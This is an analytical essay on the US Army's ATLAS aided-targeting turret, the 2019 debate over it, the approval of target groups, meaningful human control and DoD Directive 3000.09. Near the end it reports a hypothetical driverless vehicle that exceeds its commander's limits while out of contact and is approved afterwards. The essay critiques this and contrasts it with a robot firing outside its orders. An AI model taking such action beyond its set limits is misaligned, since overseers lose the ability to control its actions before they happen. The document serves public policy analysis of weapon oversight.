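# Automated target recognition and automated turrets: when human approval of a target group becomes a formality

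## Automated turrets, target recognition and the 2019 dispute over the US Army's ATLAS

An automated turret is a gun mount that uses software to detect, track and aim at targets, with or without a person approving fire. Armies want such turrets mostly for speed. The side that sees and shoots first usually wins a tank battle, and a crew working by hand has to complete several separate actions before every shot. Software can now do most of them. The US Army says a person will still make the decision to fire. In 2019 its turret project, ATLAS, set off a public argument about how much that person would actually decide, especially if one approval could cover several targets.

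### One engagement, from detection to firing

On an M1 Abrams, the Army's main tank, the commander scans for threats, picks one and swings the turret toward it. The gunner puts the crosshairs on the target, chooses between the cannon and a machine gun, enters the ammunition type into the ballistic computer, measures the range with a laser and shoots. Another crew member loads each cannon round by hand. A well-trained crew can do all this in seconds, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported in 2020, but has to repeat it for the next target.

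ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, would hand most of this work to software. SD Québec's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) reprints an account of the prototype from C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. A rotating infrared camera on top of the turret continuously scans the ground. A machine-learning algorithm trained on example images of targets searches the video for objects of interest and classifies them. A still picture of each object appears in a column on the left of a touchscreen. When the operator touches a picture, the turret turns to point the gun at the centre of that object, and the software recommends which ammunition to use and whether to fire a single shot or a burst. The operator can accept the recommendation, change the settings or break off. To fire, the operator pulls a trigger.

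When a Breaking Defense reporter tapped the picture of some dummy infantry, the prototype selected a burst of explosive shells, with fuses set to detonate among the soldiers at points adjusted to the shape of their formation. Army scientists calculate that two well-placed bursts of this kind can kill as many infantry as 96 non-explosive rounds. For a vehicle, the system recommended one armour-piercing round. It did not yet rank its targets, but the Army planned to add an algorithm to show the operator which one posed the biggest threat.

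Automatic target recognition, or ATR, is software that detects and classifies objects. Aided target recognition, or AiTR, may use the same code, but it presents candidate targets to a person, who decides. Fire control is the equipment that computes the aim, chooses the ammunition and releases the shot. In the ATLAS prototype, the recognition software and the fire control came from separate Army projects, and either could be installed on another vehicle without the other.

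Classifying an object is a separate step from judging whether it is hostile. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*, an article of March 2019, Don Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, said the algorithm might report a human who appears to be carrying a weapon, and the soldier would then judge whether that human was an enemy. At a conference that October, Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, described a turret whose software would do everything. *Can the Army perfect an AI strategy for a fast and deadly future?* (Atherton, 2019) quotes him describing how it distinguishes a Volkswagen from a Russian-made troop carrier, determines that the Volkswagen is harmless, ranks the remaining vehicles by danger, checks which ones are pointing toward it, computes a firing solution for each and shoots. Jette was describing what he wanted engineers to build, however, and the prototype that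 the Army showed a year later neither ranked targets nor fired by itself.

A person is *in the loop* if each attack needs that person's approval, and *on the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. If nobody does either, people are *out of the loop*. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so a weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous. Sailors have long been able to set the Navy's Aegis system to work this way, launching interceptors at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a button, according to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). ATLAS differed from Aegis because it would look for ground vehicles, which nearly always have people inside.

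### The ATLAS programme

The US military began experimenting in 2003 with SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, and sent it to Iraq in 2007. According to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), the programme ended after the robot started moving its gun unpredictably, and the military avoided research on armed ground robots for years afterwards.

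In February 2019 the Army published a notice asking companies and universities for ideas for what was then called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Automated* System (ATLAS). It wanted ground combat vehicles that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process". The system would combine sensors, processing and fire control in one weapon, Inside Defense reported, and the Army invited vendors to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 12 and 13 March to discuss it.

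Quartz brought the story to a general audience on 26 February, under a headline about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, told the outlet that the project looked like another significant step toward such weapons. He expected the Pentagon to drop its limits on full autonomy "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so". Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the project was much more limited, because the notice described automating *parts* of the fire control process and a person would still decide to fire. He compared ATLAS to the light in a car's wing mirror that warns of a vehicle in the blind spot, and thought it would give the person more time to decide.

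Some of the alarm came from the military's vocabulary. Russell told Breaking Defense that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. In the US military, though, "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking with it, and a new infrared sensor for a tank counts as a "lethality" upgrade. Within hours of the notice going online, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was contacting the Army to head off what he feared would be a "firestorm" of bad coverage.

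The Office of the Secretary of Defense then suggested that the Army reword the notice. The paragraph the Army added, printed in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, places all autonomous functions in the programme under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and denies that the notice signals any change in that policy. Work on ATLAS continued as before. DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019) presents the clarification as a promise that human operators can veto what the machine proposes. The word "veto" bothered Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He said he would not call it meaningful human control if the weapon chooses the target and the person can only refuse. That contested standard requires human involvement in an attack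 to be informed, timely and able to change the outcome. Sharkey wanted a person to deliberate on the legitimacy of the targets before every attack.

The Army's engineers responded that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger. Bob Stephan, the project officer, told Breaking Defense that a soldier has to press a palm switch before the gun can fire, and that otherwise the firing pin never reaches the weapon. Reago added that the crew would be involved at several points before the shot. They could turn ATLAS off, they would keep scanning with their own eyes, and they could add objects to its list or remove them. Once the gun was pointed at an object, the gunner would look through the sights, which gave the most detailed close-up view available, and make the final identification.

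Russell was unpersuaded. He told the same reporter that the approval step "could easily be eliminated" and that this made ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name". He was right on the narrow engineering point, since a small motor under software control can pull even a purely mechanical trigger. He also raised automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information. He argued that a person who is fully engaged in the decision should be looking for targets instead of waiting for the machine to offer them, because the person understands the wider situation and the chances of a mistake far better. He asked readers to imagine the algorithm operating in a truck stop parking lot.

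By October 2020 the "Automated" in ATLAS's name had become "Aided". The change matched the usage at Reago's laboratory, which had always avoided the phrase "automated target recognition" because it plays down the human role. On 28 October the Army showed the prototype to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The turret carried a 50mm cannon and was mounted on an experimental armoured vehicle, while the operator sat in a second vehicle connected by cables. That day the algorithm listed dummy infantry, dummy vehicles and one real pick-up truck as targets.

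Breaking Defense reported that 44 soldiers had tried the system since August (C4ISRNET put the number at 40). Most had used a virtual-reality copy of the display and controls, and none had fired live ammunition. The Army wanted their opinion of the interface, so the trial yielded no public figures on how often the software was wrong or how often a soldier caught the error. Evidence on speed is also limited. The Army says in *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020) that crews can engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one, but officials at Aberdeen declined to say how much faster than a tank crew the system was. They hoped the added speed would let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted that this was wise, because making sense of all the information a modern vehicle receives from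 drones and other sensors may be a full job for one person.

Officials expected a live-fire test within weeks, some months later than the June 2020 date they had first set. The Army does not appear to have published a result from one, or a decision to put ATLAS into service. The programme continued for a while. Snyder (2021), in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities*, describes laboratory sessions that revealed a practical flaw. When soldiers touched a picture, the system moved their view to the suspected target, and afterwards they could easily lose their place in the search. Engineers added a function that returns the view to where they had been searching. The flaw was small, but it shows that checking the machine's proposals can interrupt the independent search that Reago wanted crews to keep up.

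In November 2022, soldiers used ATLAS in mock combat in California during the Project Convergence exercise. Mozeyko (2023), in *Project Convergence 2022*, credits it with aided target acquisition, tracking and reporting. Photographs show the sensor on an Abrams tank fitted with laser equipment for scoring simulated hits. According to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*, the commander still had to select the targets and the weapon.

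After that the public trail of ATLAS goes faint, while its components and the laboratories behind it are easier to follow. The U.S. Army's *Large Caliber Product Office has Army modernization priorities in its sights* assigns the 50mm gun to the XM30, a planned infantry fighting vehicle. The laboratory that supplied the recognition software is now trying to put aided target recognition on small drones, according to Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. The Armaments Center, which supplied the fire control, tested new software in April 2026 that lets a remotely operated gun hit small drones from a moving vehicle, as Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, reported. (The name lives on elsewhere too: Janes describes a different ATLAS, a BAE Systems vehicle whose turret also detects, tracks and classifies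 targets automatically.)

### Jette, Russell and Work on approving a group

Jette was arguing for speed before the ATLAS notice appeared, with the slogan "Time is a weapon". The U.S. Army's *AI could be game changer for combat, says acquisition chief* covers a breakfast he had with defence reporters in January 2019, where the message was that soldiers should keep a proper level of decision-making. A digest from George Washington University quotes a remark he made that month about shooting down incoming artillery shells. If every shot needed a man in the loop, he said, "there are not enough men to put in the loop" to do it fast enough.

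In May 2019 he told the Association of the United States Army, a private body that supports the service, about a turret he had ordered. "Notice I didn't say 'then it asks to fire.' It just shoots," he said, in a recording that Field (2019) later highlighted in *Top US Army official*. His reason was that he thought it easier to engineer the whole sequence at once and add stopping points afterwards than to develop the pieces separately and make them fit.

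In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (June 2019), Jette said that the first phase would make the system as fast as possible, and that engineers would add the safety features and human controls before anyone connected it to a real gun. "There would always be a man," he said, and he described what the man would do.

In the simplest arrangement, the system presents one target at a time and does all the aiming, and a person approves or rejects each shot. Jette called this "in the loop".

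Next, Jette supposed that the system identifies five targets and proposes an order in which to shoot them. The person confirms the list, and the gun engages all five automatically, "but only the five targets that have been approved". Jette called this "on the loop", which stretches the term, because the person must authorise the attack before the gun fires, not just watch it. One human approval now covers several targets, which together form a target group. Jette accepted that the person might never see the targets directly, but he insisted that they have more than a dot on a screen. They needed some representation of the actual target to judge, perhaps a surveillance image.

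In the most far-reaching arrangement, which the Army might explore later, an officer would study surveillance data, perhaps live drone video, and give a single clearance for a platoon of robots to attack an entire group of targets. Breaking Defense pointed out that this would require an automated trigger, which ATLAS lacked. Jette gave no technical details and did not make clear whether the officer would be clearing particular vehicles visible in the video or whatever the robots later found in that area.

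He also argued on safety grounds that soldiers, who are under extreme stress in combat, may make more mistakes than robots, provided that he set the machine's parameters correctly. "It's an augmentation to the individual, it is not a replacement for the individual," he said. But he expected the turret to replace some crew members, at least the loader and possibly the gunner and commander.

Russell replied by email that the plan gave him "a sinking feeling that we are rapidly sliding down the slippery slope". He wrote that if the Army was explicitly considering a single human authorisation for an attack on a group of targets, then "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions". From there, he continued, "it's a short journey to fully autonomous tanks, ground-attack air vehicles, etc." This last point is a forecast, whereas his claim about who decides under group approval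 would be true or false as soon as the Army adopted it. Russell also rejected the usual defence of such projects, that an enemy might build them first. He said that this argument could justify anything and did not relieve a government of the duty to pursue diplomacy instead of an arms race.

Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defense had done more than anyone to interest the Pentagon in AI and robotics, wrote to the same reporter in praise of the project. He called Jette's turret "the logical first step" in learning what AI-enabled weapons can and cannot do. He argued that the Army has to see how such systems perform in the real world, gather data to train them better, and find out whether the algorithms do what their designers intended and how prone they are to error. People can usefully debate which tasks to give the system, he wrote, only after this work has produced trust in it and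 the debate can be "informed by hard data and not supposition". Russell, by contrast, had told the same publication in March that pursuing partial autonomy would worry him less if it were accompanied by a full diplomatic effort to ban full autonomy. Work did not specifically address approving targets in groups.

Jette described the turret again at the Association's meeting in October 2019 and asked his audience, "Did you hear me anywhere in there say 'man in the loop?'" He said he knew people were alarmed about the Terminator, but he would still have the system built "once through" and then add an interface for "any safety concerns we want". Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, wrote to Field that governments developing these weapons keep telling the United Nations that some meaningful human control will always remain. In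 her reading, Jette had just admitted that such control was unlikely to be feasible and explained why.

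## What a person decides when approving a group of targets

Russell objected to group approval in two sentences of an email, and they compress a longer argument. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who authorises an attack on a group gives one answer for the whole group and does not judge each target in it.
2. Each shot still requires a judgement that this object is a target and that now is the time to fire at it.
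3. If the person does not make that judgement, the algorithm does.
4. Therefore the algorithm makes the recognition and firing decisions.
5. A weapon whose algorithm already makes those decisions needs little further change to work without the person.
6. Therefore full autonomy is a short journey away.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell explained what it means for an algorithm to decide something by comparing these weapons with chess programs. People write a chess program and start it, but they do not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and calculates a move from what is on the board. He argued that a weapon makes decisions in the same sense if its choice of target depends on images from its camera, because the operator did not have that information when sending the weapon out.

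One way to test who made a decision is to ask what information it depended on and whether the person had that information when giving approval. The answer varies a good deal with the kind of approval.

### Single approval, approval by list and approval by description

In single approval, the person approves one object on the display and the gun fires at it. In approval by list, the person approves several objects that the software has already detected and shown. In approval by description, the person approves an attack on whatever meets stated criteria within a given area and period, and the software finds the objects afterwards. The table divides an attack into six decisions and shows who makes each one.

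| Decision | Single approval | Approval by list | Approval by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects to attack | Software proposes, person chooses | Software proposes, person confirms | Software, using the person's criteria |
| Whether each object is a valid target | Person | Person, after examining each one | Person for the category, software for each object |
| Whether it is still valid when the gun fires | Person, moments before | Software, a watching person, or nobody | Software, or nobody |
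| Order of attack | Person | Software proposes, person confirms | Software |
| Timing of each shot | Person | Software | Software, within the time limit |
| When to stop | Person, by withholding the next approval | When the list runs out or somebody intervenes | When the time runs out or somebody intervenes |

Jette's five targets are a list, and the software also proposes their order. With Jette's platoon of robots, the officer could give the robots either a list of particular vehicles picked out in the drone video or a description of what they may attack, such as any armoured vehicle in a valley until dark.

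A person can judge each target on a list and then approve them all with one answer, just as an editor who sends five articles to print with one signature may have read all five. One answer for a group therefore doesn't have to mean that nobody judged its members. Jette wanted the controller to see enough of each target to analyse it to some extent, and somebody who does this for five pictures has made five judgements before giving one answer. By the chess test, the algorithm has not recognised these targets on its own, since the person had the pictures too. The premise may still be true in practice if people don't examine every picture when one button approves them all, which is an empirical question.

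The firing decisions fit Russell's description better. Suppose a person approves a list of vehicles, the gun destroys the first, and the crew of the fourth see this and climb out with their hands up. The software could notice and hold fire, or the person could, if he or she is still watching and has a way to stop the gun. Russell's argument leaves out the possibility that nobody does. If the turret can't recheck a target before each shot, no algorithm decides that the fourth vehicle is still a fair target, and the gun fires on an outdated approval. The delay between approval and firing may be a few seconds for one turret, but it could be much longer for a platoon of robots crossing a valley.

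In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, judges whether the law permits an attack on that kind of target, and confirms that the object in the weapon's path is the one the information concerns. Sari calls the last task individuation. Jette's promise that the gun would engage only the five approved targets was a promise about individuation, and keeping it depends on tracking software. If an approved truck drives behind a barn and a different truck comes out, the tracker may carry the approval over to the wrong one. Sari points out that Danish and Norwegian military manuals require forces to keep reassessing an object until they attack it, even if it is on an approved list.

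When a person approves targets by description, they cannot single out a particular object because there isn't one yet. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an assigned area searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its operators have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets and how close a match has to be. But Sari argues that the legal duty concerns the particular object, not the category. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

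Sari's analysis supports Russell's on who recognises the targets, at least for approval by description. But Russell wants a ban, while Sari finds nothing in the treaty that requires humans to carry out every step of verification. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make the legal judgements, and therefore asks commanders to assess in advance every possible strike across the whole area and period of operation. Sari objects that nobody can classify an object before it has been found. The same difficulty applies to weighing civilian harm, which depends on where the target is and what is next to it.

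As Sari describes it, military target selection narrows a large pool of candidates in stages, and people still choose the categories, the area, the time limit and the level of certainty. The algorithm therefore makes only some of the decisions. How much people's choices determine what is targeted depends partly on the sensor. A sensor can detect a hostile radar by the same signal that makes it a target. A turret looking for tanks relies on learned features of shape and heat, which are only proxies for what matters legally, and farm machinery may share some of them.

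In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a human who works as a gate, without whom the system produces no result, and one who works as a switch, able to interrupt a system that otherwise runs by itself. They count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it becomes. A widely used scale of automation places "executes if the human approves" just one level below "executes unless the human vetoes in time", but Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind. In their terms, approval by list is a gate, and an army would have to remove it to reach full autonomy.

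Approval by description authorizes the mission as a whole but not any particular shot. Once the officer has set the limits, the weapon selects and attacks objects without another human act, which meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. If the Army approved attacks this way, it would already be using autonomous weapons. Russell's forecast therefore depends on the difference between approving a list of targets and approving a description, which can be small. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. The pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to the manufacturer, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target, and automatic selection of a second target is a possible future upgrade.

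Public assurances about the human role do not always hold when a person approves a group of targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement in which the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote that people would always have the last word on which targets to fire at, which to spare and when to fire. This is exactly true when a person approves a single target. Somebody who approves a list decides what to shoot but not exactly when, and somebody who approves a description does not decide whether or when any particular object is shot.

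### Errors in a group, and what a reviewer can remove

As a hypothetical example, suppose software classifies each object correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all five targets on a list are right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of such lists would contain at least one mistake.

The errors may well not be independent, because similar vehicles in the same light can lead the software to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where the software gets all five right or all five wrong, the whole list is right 95% of the time, which is more often than if the errors were independent. The average number of mistakes per list is the same, but one approval in 20 releases five wrong shots. With independent errors, that would happen about once in three million lists.

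A single reliability figure also doesn't show how many objects in the area the software could mistake for targets. Suppose an area contains 20 valid targets and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software detects 90% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles. It then nominates 18 valid targets and 4 civilian vehicles, so 18% of its nominations are wrong. If the area contains 2,000 civilian vehicles, the same software nominates 18 valid targets and 40 civilian vehicles, so 69% of its nominations are wrong.

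If a careful reviewer rejects 75% of the invalid nominations and mistakenly rejects 10% of the valid ones, about 16 valid targets and 1 invalid one remain in the quieter area, and the share of errors falls from 18% to about 6%. If a hurried reviewer approves 98% of valid and invalid nominations alike, the share stays at 18%.

| Share of targets that are wrong | 200 civilian vehicles | 2,000 civilian vehicles |
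|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18% | 69% |
| After the careful reviewer | 6% | 38% |
| After the hurried reviewer | 18% | 69% |

The hurried reviewer's approval is a formality, meaning that it is about equally likely whether or not the target is valid. A short formula shows why this property matters more than the number of approvals:

*odds that an approved target is valid = odds before review × (chance of approving a valid target ÷ chance of approving an invalid one)*

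In the quieter area, the odds that a target is valid before review are 18 to 4, or 4.5 to 1. The careful reviewer approves 90% of valid targets and 25% of invalid ones, a ratio of 3.6, so approval raises the odds to about 16 to 1. The hurried reviewer approves valid and invalid targets at the same rate, a ratio of 1, so approval leaves the odds unchanged.

The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether approval is a formality. A person who rejected half of all nominations by tossing a coin would look strict, but 18% of the approved targets would still be wrong. Someone who approves 99% of nominations may be doing excellent work if the rejected 1% are the only invalid ones. Judging the person's work requires knowing how often they approve valid targets and how often they approve invalid ones, and in a war perhaps nobody can establish afterwards which targets were valid.

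The careful reviewer's 75% is also a generous assumption, because the reviewer would have to notice the software's mistakes. Baum and Laux point out that two people can hold the same position in a process while one forms a judgement independently of the machine and the other forms it through the machine. A gunner who looks through separate sights is better placed to catch an error than one who sees only the still picture that the algorithm cropped and labelled.

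Careful review also takes time. At six seconds a picture, reviewing 22 nominations takes more than two minutes, and reviewing 58 takes nearly six minutes. An army that bought the turret to engage targets three times faster will feel some pressure to shorten the review, and the obvious way is to approve the whole list at once. Breaking Defense compared the danger to tapping "accept" on a smartphone's new terms and conditions without reading them.

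The difference between a real approval and one that is only a formality may also come to matter legally. Governments have been negotiating a definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Sari reports that the June 2026 draft excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". Some delegations worry about definitions that a state could escape by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's proposals.

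With approval by description, there are no nominations to review, but a person can still reduce errors by choosing where and when to send the weapon. In the table, 18% of the weapon's targets are wrong when it is sent to the area with 200 civilian vehicles and no one reviews its nominations, compared with 38% when it is sent to the area with 2,000 and a person carefully reviews every nomination. Choosing the place and time can therefore reduce errors more than reviewing nominations, but only if the commander knows roughly what is in the area and the traffic does not change before the weapon arrives. The commander's approval contributes very little if they would have signed the same order for either area.

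In his 2022 essay, Russell remarked that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an army worried about failure could send three instead of one. If each weapon succeeds independently, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. But sending more weapons only makes up for misses, and three weapons searching the same streets also have three chances to attack the wrong vehicle.

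### Artillery, weapons-free orders and minefields

An experienced officer might find this overly fussy, because commanders have long approved attacks on groups, and nobody says that a cannon shell makes the targeting decisions.

Artillery seems the clearest case. When an officer orders fire on a wood where enemy infantry are sheltering, no one approves each soldier as a target. By Russell's test, the officer still makes the decision, because the shells land roughly where the guns were aimed and do not act on any information the officer lacked. The officer may not know who is in the wood but knows that anyone there may die, and has to decide on that basis. A robot that searches the wood for soldiers takes over part of that decision, because it acts on information the officer did not have.

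This reply preserves Russell's claim about who decides, but it gives little reason to prefer artillery, since shells hit buses as readily as tanks. If the alternative is to bombard the whole of the quieter area in the example above, software that wrongly flags 4 civilian vehicles out of 200 could easily kill fewer civilians. A weapon could leave more of the decision to software and still hurt fewer people. Russell would probably accept this. He wrote in 2022 that both sides had concentrated too much on targeting accuracy, and that the comparison assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they already use drones. He argued that civilian deaths could rise if more parties used these weapons more often and in less clear-cut settings.

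A weapons-free order is closer to what Jette had in mind for his platoon. In air defence, it permits crews to fire at any aircraft they have not positively recognised as friendly. The commander approves a description of the targets without seeing them, but each crew looks at a particular aircraft, decides whether the order covers it, and can hold fire if something seems wrong. The order passes the individual decisions down to the crews, and if robots replace the crews, no person makes those decisions. An advocate of the robots could answer that frightened soldiers make many of these decisions badly, as Jette said. But that is a reason to let the algorithm decide, so an advocate who gives it accepts Russell's point that the algorithm would be deciding.

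Minefields are the hardest precedent for Russell to answer, since no operator is present when a mine goes off. Sari replies that a mine does not select targets. It explodes because a person or vehicle is near, whereas the Harpy searches for objects that match its criteria. This reply may not help much, since a weapon with criteria sounds preferable to one without. A better reply is perhaps that minefields are a poor argument for approving targets without judging each one. Governments found them dangerous enough to civilians to write special rules for them, and a 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether for its member states.

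Homing missiles show that there is no sharp line between these categories. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the person who fires one normally expects it to find a particular ship or radar. Sari notes that if the same person widens the search area and lets the seeker accept any member of a class, the missile works more like the Harpy. A description narrow enough to fit only one object is almost a list. If the vehicles on a list have since driven away and changed places, the list identifies them little better than a description would.

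### Accounts of meaningful human control

Much of the literature discusses these problems under the term "meaningful human control." *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a British campaign group. It adds that the phrase still has no agreed definition and is not part of the law of war. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still argues that the US Defense Department should adopt it. The main accounts disagree most about whether control has to apply to each target.

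Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the most theoretical account in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Applied to a weapon, this theory produces two conditions. The first, usually called tracking, is that the system as a whole, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. The second, tracing, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

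Approval that has become a formality fails the tracking condition almost by definition. The strongest reason not to fire at a vehicle is that it is civilian, but a hurried reviewer is no less likely to approve the target when it is. The software might still rule out civilian vehicles, but the human review does nothing to help. On this account, an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. A weapon approved to attack anything that fits a description could meet the standard if it reliably stopped attacking when the reasons changed, and if somebody who understood its weaknesses had chosen to send it. Critics may find this too permissive. The account is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing how a system would behave in situations that have not yet come up.

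In 2015, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre proposed a more practical standard. They asked that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful. They also asked for adequate design, testing and training. The standard applies more to the use of the weapon than to each object it hits, so artillery and homing missiles can meet it. Approval of Jette's five targets could easily meet it if the pictures were good. Whether an order to attack any armoured vehicle in the valley until dark would meet it depends on what the officer knew about the valley.

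Noel Sharkey divides human supervision of attacks into five levels. At the first and highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and the person chooses which to attack. At the third, the program chooses and the person must approve. At the fourth, the program chooses and the person has a limited time to veto. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. Sharkey accepts the first level and might accept the second if the person really deliberates. He rejects the third because of automation bias.

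Sharkey's ladder distinguishes between choosing from a list and approving a list. The operator of the ATLAS prototype chooses an object from a column of pictures on a touchscreen. In Jette's example with five targets, the software has already settled on the targets and their order, and the person approves them by saying yes. The screen might show the same information in both cases. The distinction depends on the psychological claim that people think harder when they choose than when they confirm, which experiments can test.

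### The proposal to speak of human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think the problem is the word "control". Using earlier reviews, they list what most definitions of meaningful human control share: trained and well-informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a predictable and tested system, and clear accountability. In their view, such close supervision loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. It may also be impossible when an enemy jams the radio link.

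One proposal borrows from mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under the proposal, a machine could be one of those subordinates. This amounts to a defence of approval by description that adds the commander's purpose to the category, area and time.

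The proposal usefully focuses on what the commander does beforehand, which made more difference than careful review in the arithmetic above. It also addresses the precedent of the weapons-free order directly, by treating the robot as the crew. That substitution is its weakness. Mission command works because commanders and subordinates trust each other and share training and a common culture, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines. A commander can at most have confidence in a machine. Hepworth and colleagues answer worries about accountability by saying that a chain of responsible people always leads up to a machine's deployment. That may be true, but a commander can be responsible for a decision without having made it. The Cove, a website for Australian Army professionals, raises the related problem that commanders already have to answer for AI-derived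 target recommendations they had no part in building.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to notify him, with a recommendation, of any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he hears about it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success and as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. Such initiative is harder to accept in an attack. If a robot out of contact fires at something a little outside its orders, because its software calculates that the shot serves the commander's purpose, he can approve or condemn the shot only after it has been fired.

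## What official rules require of a human approval

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete each attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Getting the commander's approval afterwards would therefore violate the policy, even if the weapon fired only a little outside its orders. The directive does let one approval cover several targets, provided they are particular targets and not just a type of target.

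### Target groups in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current directive is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which was in force when Jette and Russell argued about the turret. Both versions classify weapons by what the operator does, so a weapon with crude software can count as autonomous while one with very advanced software does not.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

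Jette's turret is therefore semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected the five targets. The directive expressly lets software do nearly everything else: find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected and time each shot. Russell said that under group approval the algorithm would be making the firing decisions. The Pentagon had already accepted this for the timing of shots in 2012 and did not consider it autonomy.

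Jette's platoon of robots could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the order. They are semi-autonomous if the officer watching the drone video tells them to attack a particular column of tanks on the ridge, but autonomous if the order is to attack any armoured vehicle in the valley until dark, because the officer has then named a class. This distinction resembles the one between a list and a description, though a formation is not quite either. An officer can select a column of twelve vehicles without looking closely at the ninth, and the definition refers only to "potential targets". The directive therefore permits the kind of approval that Russell objected to.

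The directive is also fairly permissive about missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets will be within its "acquisition basket", the area it can search. The directive sets no minimum for that probability and no maximum size for the basket.

An approval that had become a formality would seem to satisfy the definition. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or group for engagement, and does not require the operator to examine anything or be able to refuse. In this sense, the hurried reviewer in the earlier example selected every approved target.

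The directive also requires weapons of both kinds to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must clearly show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do. But the US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level of judgment. The directive sets no minimum time per target and does not require measuring how often operators reject bad targets.

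### Which weapons need senior review

The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, but it does not ban any. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

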